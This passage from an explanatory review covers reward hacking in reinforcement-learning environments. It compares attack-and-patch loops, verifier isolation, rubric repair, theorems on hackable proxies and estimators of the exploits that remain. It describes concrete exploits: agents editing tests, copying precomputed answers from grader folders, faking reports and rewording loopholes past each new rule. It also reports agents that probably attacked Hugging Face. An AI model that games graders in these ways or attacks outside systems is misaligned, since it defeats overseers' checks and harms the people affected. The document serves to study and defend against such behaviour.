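Another limitation is that the set of submissions being scored is fixed. Zhong and colleagues defend this choice because their outside attackers never see the verifier or learn their scores, so changing the verifier could not change what they submit. That is a fair argument for a one-off evaluation. But a policy in training receives a score for every attempt and can adapt to it, so zero success for old submissions is weaker evidence about such a policy.

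In October, Zeng and colleagues reported new attacks on 53 KernelBench tasks that they had hardened with their own loop. Without access to the code, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 never succeeded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. With access, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 63% of attempts, Opus 5 in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44%. The verifiers still had exploitable flaws, but the attackers rarely found them without the code.

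How much this matters for training depends on how much a policy can learn about the verifier from rewards alone. Zhong and colleagues argue that a loop should work well if its attacker belongs to the same generation as the policy, because models with similar training tend to think of the same exploits. That is plausible at the start of a training run, but less so as the policy learns from its rewards, unless developers keep updating the attacker too.

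### The cost in rejected honest work

The KernelBench run shows how easily a loop can lower the legitimate solve rate. In round 11, one fixer happened to write its own honest test solution, saw it fail, and narrowed the restriction that caused the failure. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions, up from zero. Over the next two rounds, fixers copied the broader restriction back in from other tasks, and the rate returned to zero. WebKit's developers had undone an old security fix in much the same way.

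Even in round 11, the verifier accepted only 22% of Opus 4.7's honest solutions. Opus tended to manage the GPU's math library directly, and another restriction broke programs written that way. Checking patches with an honest solver that writes in one style can therefore miss damage to solutions written in another.

Using a language model as the honest solver helps but does not remove the problem. Zhong and colleagues did this on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. Unhinted attack success fell from 39% to 17%, but the legitimate solve rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task that involved debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test caught attackers who faked the result, but it also rejected honest solvers whose improvements to the model changed the calculation.

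Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without its checks on patches to measure what the checks contribute. Without them, the legitimate solve rate for Opus 5 was 74.8% by round 2, compared with 92.8% for the full loop, and ended at 71.2%. Final verifier-aware attack success was also lower, at 57.5% instead of 63.1%, but this is a poor tradeoff. Starting from the full loop's final verifiers, a developer could get the same legitimate solve rate by rejecting 22% of all successful attempts at random, and that would cut attack success further, to about 49%.

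Each of the checks catches something the others miss. In an image classification task, a patch passed a replay of all 11 known honest solutions. A new solver's program then failed because it relied on an extra file that the patched environment no longer passed to the verifier. The fixer restored the file while keeping the new protection. The final legitimate solve rate was 91.2% with the replay of old solutions and 87.6% without it.

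The full loop did less well on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's legitimate solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Such losses can make the remaining exploits more attractive in training, as in the early experiments with *Kevin*. A patch that blocks one shortcut along with most legitimate solutions could therefore lead a model to learn another shortcut faster.

### Two benchmarks at zero within three rounds

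*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports the fastest progress. Its attacker, BenchJack, is a coding agent that studies a benchmark's grading system, lists its flaws and writes one exploit that works on as many tasks as possible. Another agent then patches the benchmark, and BenchJack audits the new version.

The researchers repeated this for three rounds on four benchmarks. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell in every round, from nearly 100% to below 10% on all four. It reached zero on WebArena (812 tasks about using websites) and OSWorld (369 tasks about operating a desktop computer).

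These figures measure something different from the success rates on Terminal Bench. Many tasks can share the same flaw, so a fall from 100% to zero may have required fixing only a few flaws. This helps explain why three rounds were enough here when 15 were not on Terminal Bench.

The researchers attribute this result to the original design of the four benchmarks, which keep the agent well separated from the grader and score its output by fixed rules. They chose these four because one round of patches had already worked fairly well on them, while several other benchmarks remained almost fully exploitable afterward. The result therefore applies to benchmarks with a sound basic design.

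Zero means that BenchJack could no longer build a working exploit, which is again the third meaning of convergence. This is better evidence than three failed attempts by a weak model, since BenchJack can inspect the whole benchmark and work through a list of known kinds of flaw. But the same auditor guided every round of patching, and the published test was not repeated with a different one at the end. No honest solver appears in the description of the loop either, and after the KernelBench results, a zero is hard to trust without a legitimate solve rate beside it.

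### One hundred rounds of patched regulations

Many kinds of work have no test suite, so developers reward a model according to written rules or criteria. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, where a model earns reward under a simulated regulation. Its benchmark, SocioHack, includes 32 real sets of rules with later amendments removed, such as airline ticket conditions from before airlines acted against certain ways of getting cheap fares.

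The policy reads the rules, the scoring system and any patches so far, then writes a plan. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model predicts the plan's outcome and scores it. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it to the patches. Plans that violate a patch receive no reward. The policy is the attacker here, and it trains on the rewards, so it changes between rounds, unlike the attackers in the program-grader experiments.

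In most runs this went on for ten rounds. For five of the real regulations, Liu and colleagues extended it to 100:

| Regulation | Different loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the highest score | Known real amendments rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
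| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Three of the five runs reached their highest score within the first 12 rounds, but loopholes continued to accumulate through all 100. The later exploits in those runs scored no higher, so a developer who watched only the score would have missed them.

Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit without removing the incentive behind it. In the drug patent and credit card runs, the policy kept the same exploit and reworded it to comply with each new rule. Some later plans scored poorly but still used the old method in a more respectable form.

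The 64 drug patent loopholes are therefore not 64 separate exploit mechanisms, since one adequate repair might have closed many of them. The experiment is good evidence that this way of patching leaves mechanisms open, but weak evidence that the supply of mechanisms is endless. A growing total is also consistent with the second meaning of convergence, that new mechanisms become ever rarer, because the total on a Musa-Okumoto curve grows forever even as the rate of new finds falls.

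In the final round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five runs. This does not establish that the patches worked, because no honest solver checked whether a reasonable plan could still satisfy the added rules, which numbered up to 58. In round 8, the KernelBench verifier had also rejected every attack, but it had rejected every honest solution as well.

SocioHack acknowledges other limitations. A language model simulates the consequences of each plan, and another model call decides whether two loopholes are the same. Those decisions agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 examples, but small errors could still inflate the count of distinct loopholes over 100 rounds. The policies were fairly small open models, and the paper presents its results as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of real economic risk.

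### Planted loopholes and a misleading plateau

Another 40 SocioHack environments contain loopholes that the researchers planted. Twenty are set in realistic institutions, and 20 retell the same cases in invented worlds. Discoveries in both sets levelled off quickly. In the invented worlds, the first five strategies that training found covered 50.6% of the patches for the planted loopholes on average, the first ten covered 52.1%, and later ones added nothing. The realistic versions levelled off at 52.0%.

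Liu and colleagues say that each of these environments has one main weakness, so little is left to find once the policy has found it. In real regulations, they say, many rules interact, and closing one loophole leaves others. That probably explains part of the difference, and it is a reason not to judge a loop only on planted flaws.

But the planted weaknesses had not run out, since about half of the known patches remained unmatched. Some of these may describe another aspect of a weakness already found, so they may not all represent separate mechanisms. Sampling many plans from the untrained model, with no patches, did better, covering 60.6% in the invented worlds. A policy trained on the real regulations also beat the directly trained policy by more than 15 percentage points on both planted sets, although this compares the best of several saved versions.

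Because the researchers know which exploits they planted, we can compare a flat discovery curve with the number actually present, which is rarely possible. The policy in training had almost stopped finding exploits. Its record alone would suggest that the environments had few left, but the other searchers' results show otherwise.

### Repairing a rubric

Developers often grade open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. A judge model marks which criteria an answer meets. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked and repaired rubrics that a language model had written, mainly for medical questions.

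Before a question enters training, an attacking model is given its rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer does not score at least 0.20 points higher than the attack (most scores lie between 0 and 1), the system rewrites the question and rubric and repeats the attack. After at most two rewrites, it admits the question even if the attack still succeeds.

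One question concerned an 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric rewarded answers that discussed the right topics but overlooked a miscalculated stroke risk and an unjustified reduction in a drug's dose. The repair added criteria about both errors. Under the new rubric, the average reward for answers from the model in training fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

In one set of runs, the rubric rewrites that were adopted cut the average lead of the useless answer over the honest one from 0.43 to 0.01. Even so, after the first patch during training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. If every later patch had the same 16% chance of ending the sequence, half of the rubrics would still be exploitable after four patches, and more than a third after six, which is the system's limit for one question. This is only an illustration, because later patches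 might work better or worse than the first.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A lead of 0.01 means that the useless and honest answers score about the same on average, which is a great improvement but still a poor basis for training. The rule for deciding a win also favors the attacker, because when a question enters training, the attacker wins even if the honest answer leads by 0.19. If the researchers used the same rule for the 247 cases, some of those exploits would have scored less than honest work.

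The fall from 0.43 to 0.01 probably overstates the improvement a little. The system adopted a rewrite only if a new attack achieved a smaller lead than the old one. Because an attack's score depends partly on luck, this rule favors rewrites that happened to face a weak attack.

Dai and colleagues do not regard the new exploits as a failure. They say their goal is a better rubric rather than an unbeatable one, and that a strong attacker gives each round of repair something to fix. Their training results support this view. Adding the attacks and repairs raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on a separate medical benchmark from 0.506 to 0.533. Patching can evidently be useful without converging in any of the four senses, although a gain of this size does not show what longer training would do to the rubrics that remained exploitable.

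### Why written rules may be harder to patch

The exploits that Dai and colleagues collected during training suggest two reasons why rubrics are hard to patch completely. In a third of 12,147 cases, the answer earned its points but also contained something false or unsafe that no criterion penalised. There are countless ways to be wrong about a medical question, so a list of forbidden errors will always be incomplete. Another 29% of cases depended on loose wording, such as a criterion that is met if an answer "mentions" a topic. A judge model has to interpret such wording, so it may not apply a criterion the same way every time, as a program would.

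The form of the patches matters too. Moving a test out of the agent's reach can close a whole family of exploits, including some nobody has tried. The patches in SocioHack mostly added prohibitions to a list. Paul, the commenter on Arbital's article, thought the worry applied mainly to designs that rely on such lists. The long run of reworded loopholes supports his view, but a well-chosen rewrite of the underlying incentive might have ended the run.

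The five studies do not isolate the effect of the grader. Unlike the program-based studies, SocioHack trained its attacker, and that difference alone could account for some of the later discoveries. The studies also use different measures. One counts loopholes, others measure successful attempts or exploitable tasks, and the rubric study compares the scores of two answers, so a lower number in one study does not show that its environment was safer.

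Program verifiers also differ from one another. A KernelBench task has an almost exact specification, to produce the same numbers in less time, and unhinted attacks on it fell to zero or nearly zero. A Terminal Bench task starts with an instruction in English, and its tests check only some of the instruction's requirements, so the verifier has some of the weaknesses of a rubric even though it is code.

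For some tasks, no change to the tests will help. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the agent's workspace, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. However many times the verifier is patched, it can't distinguish the honest solution from the shortcut unless the developers rebuild the environment to record what happens on the disk.

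## Is the exploit space finite, and which changes shrink it most?

The hope that patching converges depends on the number of flaws being finite. In one sense it is finite in every environment that limits the length of an attempt, because exploits are a subset of the possible attempts. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it chooses among 50,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps, there are 50,000^1,000 possible attempts, or about 10^4699.

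This kind of finiteness doesn't help a developer. Suppose one sequence in a billion is an exploit, and the developer blocks each exploit separately when it appears. An attacker that makes 256 attempts per round has a tiny chance of finding any particular exploit in that round. Even if the attacker spread its attempts evenly over all the sequences, Majumdar and Chavan's bound on the chance that a flaw remains would stay above 100% for more than 10^4700 rounds.

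Patching can work only because one repair closes many exploits. In the library task, countless token sequences would let a policy overwrite the tests, but all of them stop working when the verifier runs its own protected copy. The number of exploit mechanisms is therefore what matters.

### How repairs group exploits

That number depends partly on how developers repair the environment. If the developers of the library task forbid one command that edits the tests, every other way of editing them stays open, and they may need dozens of patches. A protected copy of the tests would have fixed the problem in one patch.

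An analyst could fit a growth model to the attacks, strategies, defences or patch changes in the KernelBench run by Zhong and colleagues, and would get a different curve each time. The test set's 133 hinted attacks came from 15 published strategies. The final verifier stopped all of them with six kinds of defence, such as running the submission and the reference program in separate processes and making the test inputs unpredictable. To reach that point, fixers working on 45 tasks had made 171 changes to the shared store of patches, and the final verifier for the tested task kept contributions from 15 of those.

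Even a count of exploitable tasks depends on the counting rules. Zhong and colleagues found 323 exploitable tasks among 1,968 in a group of terminal benchmarks, while Zeng and colleagues give 409 among 1,860. Yet both papers report 3,632 successful hacks and the same 238 exploitable SETA tasks. The counts differ only in the Terminal Bench family, where several collections overlap, and the two papers presumably removed duplicates differently. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, the exploitable share is 15% in one paper and 53% in the other.

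*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports that BenchJack's audit found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks, which have about 8,600 tasks in total. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Failures to separate the agent from the grader were fairly few but tended to expose all the tasks at once. Flaws in the scoring logic were more numerous and usually needed a separate exploit for each task.

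Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 tasks has five flaws that each make every task exploitable, and 100 of the tasks each have one further flaw of their own. Fixing the five shared flaws removes fewer than 5% of the flaws but cuts the share of exploitable tasks from 100% to 10%. Fixing only four of them leaves the share at 100%. If the benchmark doubles, it may gain no shared flaws, but it will probably gain about 100 new individual ones. So the number of flaws in the shared grading code can stay small while the total grows with every batch of tasks.

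BenchJack sorts flaws into eight classes, which its developers derived from previously reported incidents. The classes make a good checklist, but they are weak evidence that no other kinds of flaw exist, because they were bound to cover the incidents they came from.

### When is a reward impossible to hack?

A mathematical result about rewards in general is sometimes cited against patching. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can safely train on a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the one the designer cares about. They call the two rewards *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Switching to that policy would look like progress but make the results worse.

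In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it alone. This proxy sometimes gives the same reward for unequal work, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

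The second proxy fails if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 under both rewards. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens under broad conditions. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also requires the available policies to include an "open set", which roughly means that from some policy, one can adjust all the action probabilities slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

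The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If we plot policies by these frequencies, each expected reward rises at a constant rate in one direction. If the two rewards rise in different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Otherwise, they rank all policies identically. The argument needs only a small region of policies, so it still works if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

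For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action. Any two policies lie on one line, and a proxy that distinguishes between them can only match the true order or reverse it.

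Strictly speaking, the second theorem applies to a language model, although the model's random choice of tokens suggests the first. Even a trillion adjustable parameters are far too few to vary the model's behaviour independently in every situation it could meet, and computers store the parameters with limited precision, so the model can represent only a finite number of policies. The second theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, which doesn't help a developer who already has a particular test suite.

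Even where the first theorem applies, it does not imply that an exploit always remains after patching. Suppose the library verifier accepts exactly the programs that compute fines correctly, but the developers also want readable code. The verifier and the developers' true reward are then a hackable pair, because training might favour a policy that is always correct but unreadable over one that is readable and correct 99% of the time. But an attempt must still fix the fines to earn the reward. If the developers care only about the fines, the verifier matches their goal exactly, which the theorem allows.

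The theorem also doesn't show how many pairs of policies a proxy misranks, how much the errors matter, or whether training would encounter them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They conclude that designers should restrict the policies available to the agent or limit how hard it optimises. Neither would make a typical verifier unhackable in their strict sense, but both could prevent the agent from reaching the worst exploits.

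Repeated repair provably works in at least one setting. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a proxy reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, then fit a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and repeat. For a variant of this method, they prove that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero if the true reward of an attempt is a weighted sum of features the designers already know.

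A robot with 30 rooms to clean can choose from more than a billion combinations of rooms, but its designer has only 30 weights to learn, and each comparison gives information about many combinations at once. The proof also requires a version of the method that seeks out informative comparisons when the usual ones fall short, much as Majumdar and Chavan's theorem requires every flaw to have some chance of discovery. Developers who grade medical answers are in a worse position because they cannot list every feature that makes an answer good or bad.

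### Isolation compared with patching

Isolating the verifier from the agent changes the environment's design instead of patching one observed exploit. Zeng and colleagues did this on Terminal Bench before starting their hardening loop. Their system ran each task's reference solution in a disposable workspace and recorded where the solution wrote files. It then graded every attempt in a fresh workspace that received files only from those locations, so the agent could no longer edit the verifier or the programs the verifier relied on.

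They also ran the loop without this isolation, which makes it possible to compare the two measures. The figures are success rates for Claude Opus 5 on the 102 tasks:

| Defence | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Patching only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

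Isolation alone worked slightly better than the whole patching loop alone against unhinted attacks, and far better against hinted ones. The hints described published exploits, many of which depend on sharing a workspace with the verifier. Isolation also didn't cause more honest work to be rejected, as Opus 5's legitimate solve rate was 93.1% before and 94.4% after.

Against attackers who could read the verifier, isolation alone lowered the success rate by about three points, patching alone by between six and seven, and the two together by 36. This would make sense if most tasks have both flaws that isolation fixes and flaws that patching fixes, since an attacker needs only one. The patches achieved little without isolation, so the 96.1% on its own greatly understates isolation's value.

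The 18.3% also needs careful interpretation, because after isolation all three attacking models did worse with hints than without. The hints probably led them to try exploits that no longer worked. GPT-5.6-Sol's hinted success fell from 88.2% to 3.9%, while its verifier-aware success rose from 82.4% to 89.9%. An environment can therefore be almost fully exploitable even when known exploits rarely succeed.

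How much isolation helps also depends on the tasks. On KernelBench, where Zeng and colleagues also moved program timing out of the agent's reach, Opus 5's unhinted success fell from 93.1% to 3.1%. On SETA it fell only from 90.1% to 62.8%. KernelBench tasks share one grading method, so one change can protect them all, while SETA's generated tasks check many things in different ways.

Isolating the verifier, for example by moving it to another machine, cannot prevent exploits that work through the agent's own output. In one task from Zeng and colleagues' audit, an agent had to write a program that monitors disk health. The program ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk by its file name, but the verifier accepted its reports. In another task, the agent put a required setting in a comment, where it had no effect, and the verifier's text search found it there.

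The boundary may also need patches. The first version usually let the agent's whole working directory through, which could include altered tests or programs. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without letting the fixer change which files crossed the boundary, Opus 5's verifier-aware success ended at 86.6% instead of 63.1%.

### When a patch leaves the design alone

In the BenchJack experiments, a coding agent patched each benchmark once without moving the boundary. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack made new attacks on the patched benchmarks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports for coding agents to resolve, and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit.

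A developer who only replayed the old exploits would have recorded nearly every benchmark as fixed. The four that resisted the second attack are the well-isolated benchmarks that later went through three rounds of patching. In the others, the agent could often influence the program that graded it, so it could get around the checks the patch had added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* describes these flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". Zeng and colleagues' system isolated the verifiers automatically, which suggests that undoing these choices need not take much manual work.

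Design changes also help when nobody tells the agent to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks such as analysing logs and training small prediction models. The ordinary environments kept grading scripts and related files near the agent's workspace, as is common practice. The hardened ones restricted file access, protected the grading code, checked each step of the work and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

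Protecting the boundary around the grading code was the most effective single measure and cut exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. All the measures together cut them by 87.7%, so they must have blocked partly different exploits. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 found precomputed answers in a folder meant for the grader and copied them. With the folder removed, it did the work itself.

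The 0.8% rate is probably too low. Thaman detected exploits with fixed rules based on known kinds of cheating, and a hardened environment pushes agents towards kinds that the rules may not cover. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had passed found no missed exploits, but a check that small could easily find none even if several percent of such runs contained exploits, many times the reported rate.

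The number of exploits also depends on how attractive they are. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that needed about twice as many steps to solve honestly but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The exploit rate rose for every model. For example, it rose from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluation design keeps up with the models.

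### Removing a class of faults from software

Software engineers have had their clearest successes against faults in a similar way, by making a whole class of them difficult or impossible to write. Programs in C and C++ can accidentally read or write memory outside the area set aside for them, and attackers often exploit such errors. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could do this, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe.

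Google began writing much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code in place. By its own count, memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. In terms of the earlier model of new code and fixes, developers added memory-safety faults more slowly, and the existing stock then shrank as people found and fixed old ones.

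In 2025 Google also reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, but age alone can hardly explain so large a difference. Rust doesn't prevent most logic errors, just as isolation doesn't fix a verifier that checks the wrong thing.

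Formal proof goes further. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the small core that controls what all other programs may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what a mathematical specification requires. Testing and automated analysis had found 16 defects before the team began to verify the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years.

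It also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler. The proofs still do not cover timing, so attackers may learn secrets from how long operations take. If the assumptions hold, a proof can establish that no fault of the specified kind remains, which a record of failed attacks cannot do.

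Most verifiers can't be proven correct because they have no exact specification. The boundary around a verifier is a better candidate for proof, because "the agent cannot change the grading code" is a precise statement even when "the agent wrote a good report" is not. Proving that the boundary holds would not make it any more certain that the report is good.

### What the verifier cannot see or control

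In some tasks, like the file-wiping one described earlier, the verifier cannot distinguish honest work from a shortcut, so blocking the shortcut also means rejecting the honest solution. Zeng and colleagues found a milder case in which an agent had to record a program's network traffic and list the addresses the program contacted. The agent copied the addresses from the program's source code instead, and the verifier checked only the list.

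Isolation can make this problem worse because a verifier that receives only finished files loses any evidence in the workspace of how the agent produced them. Developers can preserve that evidence in a log the agent cannot alter.

Isolation is also harder when a task needs live websites or other outside systems. These systems have flaws that the environment's developers did not create and cannot patch, and the owners may change the systems at any time. An agent may also do harm there. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

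Developers can replace an outside system with a simulation, which keeps the agent contained but may teach it the wrong behavior. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the first theorem of Skalse and colleagues to this case. If the available policies include an open set, any simulation that does not rank policies exactly as reality does will reverse the order of at least one pair, even when the reward is perfect. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which all policies score the same. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not generally prevent these reversals, although it does for rewards. However, the paper proves that reversals above a chosen size cannot occur if the agent's planning horizon is short enough for the simulation's accuracy. Longer tasks therefore need more accurate simulations.

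## How can one estimate what remains, and when may patching stop?

However well developers isolate a verifier, at some point they have to stop attacking and patching it. The total number of exploits estimated from a fitted growth curve is a poor guide to when, because it depends on which curve the analyst picked. Ecologists can estimate how many species live in a forest from how often they have caught each one, without assuming a particular discovery curve. *STADS* applies their methods to software testing by treating each test input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. In a reinforcement-learning environment, each attack would be an animal and each exploit mechanism a species.

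### Estimates from repeated finds

Suppose attackers make 200 attacks on an environment while nobody patches it. They find 12 mechanisms, five of them once, two twice and five more than twice. The Good-Turing estimator estimates the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next attack reveals a new mechanism. It divides the number of mechanisms seen once, f1, by the number of attacks, n. Here that is 5/200, or 2.5%.

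This works because, if all 200 attacks come from the same source, each was equally likely to come last. The last attack would have revealed a new mechanism only if no other attack used the same one, which is true of five attacks. It therefore had a 5 in 200 chance of revealing something new, and the next attack has about the same chance. Because the estimate rests on only five attacks, it is rough, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

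A discovery probability of 2.5% could come from one unseen mechanism or from hundreds of rarer ones. Anne Chao's estimator gives a lower bound on their number by also using f2, the number of mechanisms seen twice:

f1²/(2f2) = 25/4, or about 6.

The formula comes from comparing three probabilities. If attackers use a mechanism λ times on average in 200 attacks, they miss it with probability e^(−λ), see it once with probability λe^(−λ), and see it twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. If N mechanisms all have the same λ, putting the expected counts into the formula gives (Nλe^(−λ))²/(Nλ²e^(−λ)) = Ne^(−λ), which is the expected number missed. If the mechanisms differ, the expected number missed is larger than the formula gives. A thousand extra mechanisms, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being used in an attack, would probably not appear in 200 attacks, so the estimate would still be six.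 Chao's figure may therefore be too low to use safely as N in Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound.

The estimate is also unstable in small samples. If one of the five mechanisms seen once had appeared twice, it would have dropped from 6.3 to 2.7. When no mechanism has appeared exactly twice, Böhme substitutes f1(f1 − 1)/2, which would be 10 here.

The two estimates together give a forecast. If 6.25 mechanisms are unseen and the next attack has a 2.5% chance of finding one, another 200 attacks should find

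6.25 × (1 − 0.996^200) = 3.4

more, on average. *STADS* passes on the ecologists' rule of thumb that nobody should forecast beyond a doubling of the sample.

### Two teams and planted flaws

Developers can estimate how many mechanisms remain unfound with *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Developers can use two teams of attackers in place of the two catches. Suppose one team finds 20 mechanisms and the other, working separately, finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's mechanisms. If it has also found half of all the mechanisms, there are 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so five remain.

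This calculation requires that a mechanism one team has found is no easier than average for the other team to find. Similar models break this requirement. Suppose an environment has 20 easy mechanisms and 20 hard ones, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team finds 20, with about 16 in common, so the estimated total is about 24. Together the teams have found nearly 24, so they would conclude that almost none are left, when about 16 remain. Mechanisms that neither team would think of do not affect the estimate.

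Real data from Rajan show this bias. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three independent runs and found 28, 29 and 28 of them exploitable. Thirty-five tasks were exploitable in at least one run and 29 in at least two, so six appeared in only one run, eight in exactly two and 21 in all three. Two typical runs would share about 24 tasks, which gives an estimated total of 34, fewer than the 35 the three runs found.

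Chao's method for repeated runs does slightly better, adding one or two unseen exploitable tasks to the 35. But this total applies only to Sonnet 5.5. The older Sonnet 4 found 11 exploitable tasks with the same prompt, and a stronger model might find more than 37.

Similar models tend to find the same exploits. Zhong and colleagues count this overlap as an advantage for hardening, but it makes capture-recapture underestimate how many exploits remain. Teams built on models from different developers should reduce the bias, since such models often use different exploits. But if the teams deliberately divide the work, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

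In a third method, *seeding*, developers plant known flaws and see how many the attackers find. If attackers find eight of ten planted flaws along with 12 genuine ones, they seem to find 80% of flaws. That suggests there are 15 genuine flaws, three of them still unfound. But people plant the kinds of flaw they already know about, which may be easier to find than the rest, and that would make the estimate too low. Liu and colleagues' planted loopholes also behaved differently from loopholes in real regulations.

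Rajan tested graders for scientific work with a method close to seeding. He took the correct outputs of 40 tasks and spoiled them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, rather than planting flaws in the verifiers. He then ran 780 spoiled outputs through the tasks' own verifiers, and five verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs. An attacking model had exploited none of those five tasks in single attempts, and a more persistent attacker had failed on the four it finished.

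The attackers had therefore found none of five known flaws. With only five cases, their true rate of finding such flaws could be as high as 45% or as low as zero. If it is zero, no number of failed attacks would show that flaws of this kind were absent. Rajan's explanation is that attackers look for shortcuts, while spoiled outputs expose loose tolerances and unchecked parts of the answer.

### Counting while patching

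All these methods assume a fixed set of mechanisms that attackers can find more than once. If developers patch every mechanism as soon as it appears, nothing appears twice. The Good-Turing estimate then becomes the number of mechanisms found divided by the number of attacks, which is the average rate of discovery since the search began. That is too high if discoveries have been slowing down. It may be too low if the last patch exposed exploits that a more popular one was hiding. In capture-recapture, a second team that attacks a perfectly patched version will find none of the mechanisms the first team found, so the estimated total will be infinite.

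Developers can avoid this by working in batches. They freeze a version, attack it many times, record every use of every mechanism, and only then patch. Counts from different versions should stay separate. Attacking an unpatched copy later also gives valid counts, but only for the old version, so they leave out anything the patches introduced.

### How the estimators did in fuzzing

*STADS* tested Good-Turing and Chao's estimator on six widely used programs. AFL, a popular greybox fuzzer, ran on each program ten times for 100 hours. The "species" were distinct paths through a program's code, and each program had hundreds or thousands of them.

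For four programs, the estimated total was on average within 10% of its reference value after 12 hours. The other two, the XML library libxml2 and the encryption library OpenSSL, took 48 hours. These results make the estimator look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the reference value was the same run's figure at 100 hours, and any estimate must converge on that figure as the run nears 100 hours.

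The average estimates for the two difficult programs, worked out from the share of paths that AFL had supposedly found, kept rising:

| Hours of fuzzing | libxml2, paths found | libxml2, estimated total | OpenSSL, paths found | OpenSSL, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,071 | 8,900 | 1,041 | 1,210 |
| 48 | 6,672 | 9,900 | 1,356 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 7,656 | 11,600 | 1,444 | 1,630 |

When Böhme extended the libxml2 runs to 800 hours, AFL found an average of 10,846 paths, more than the total estimated at 48 hours. A rising estimate of the total is the warning sign here, as it is when a growth curve is refitted.

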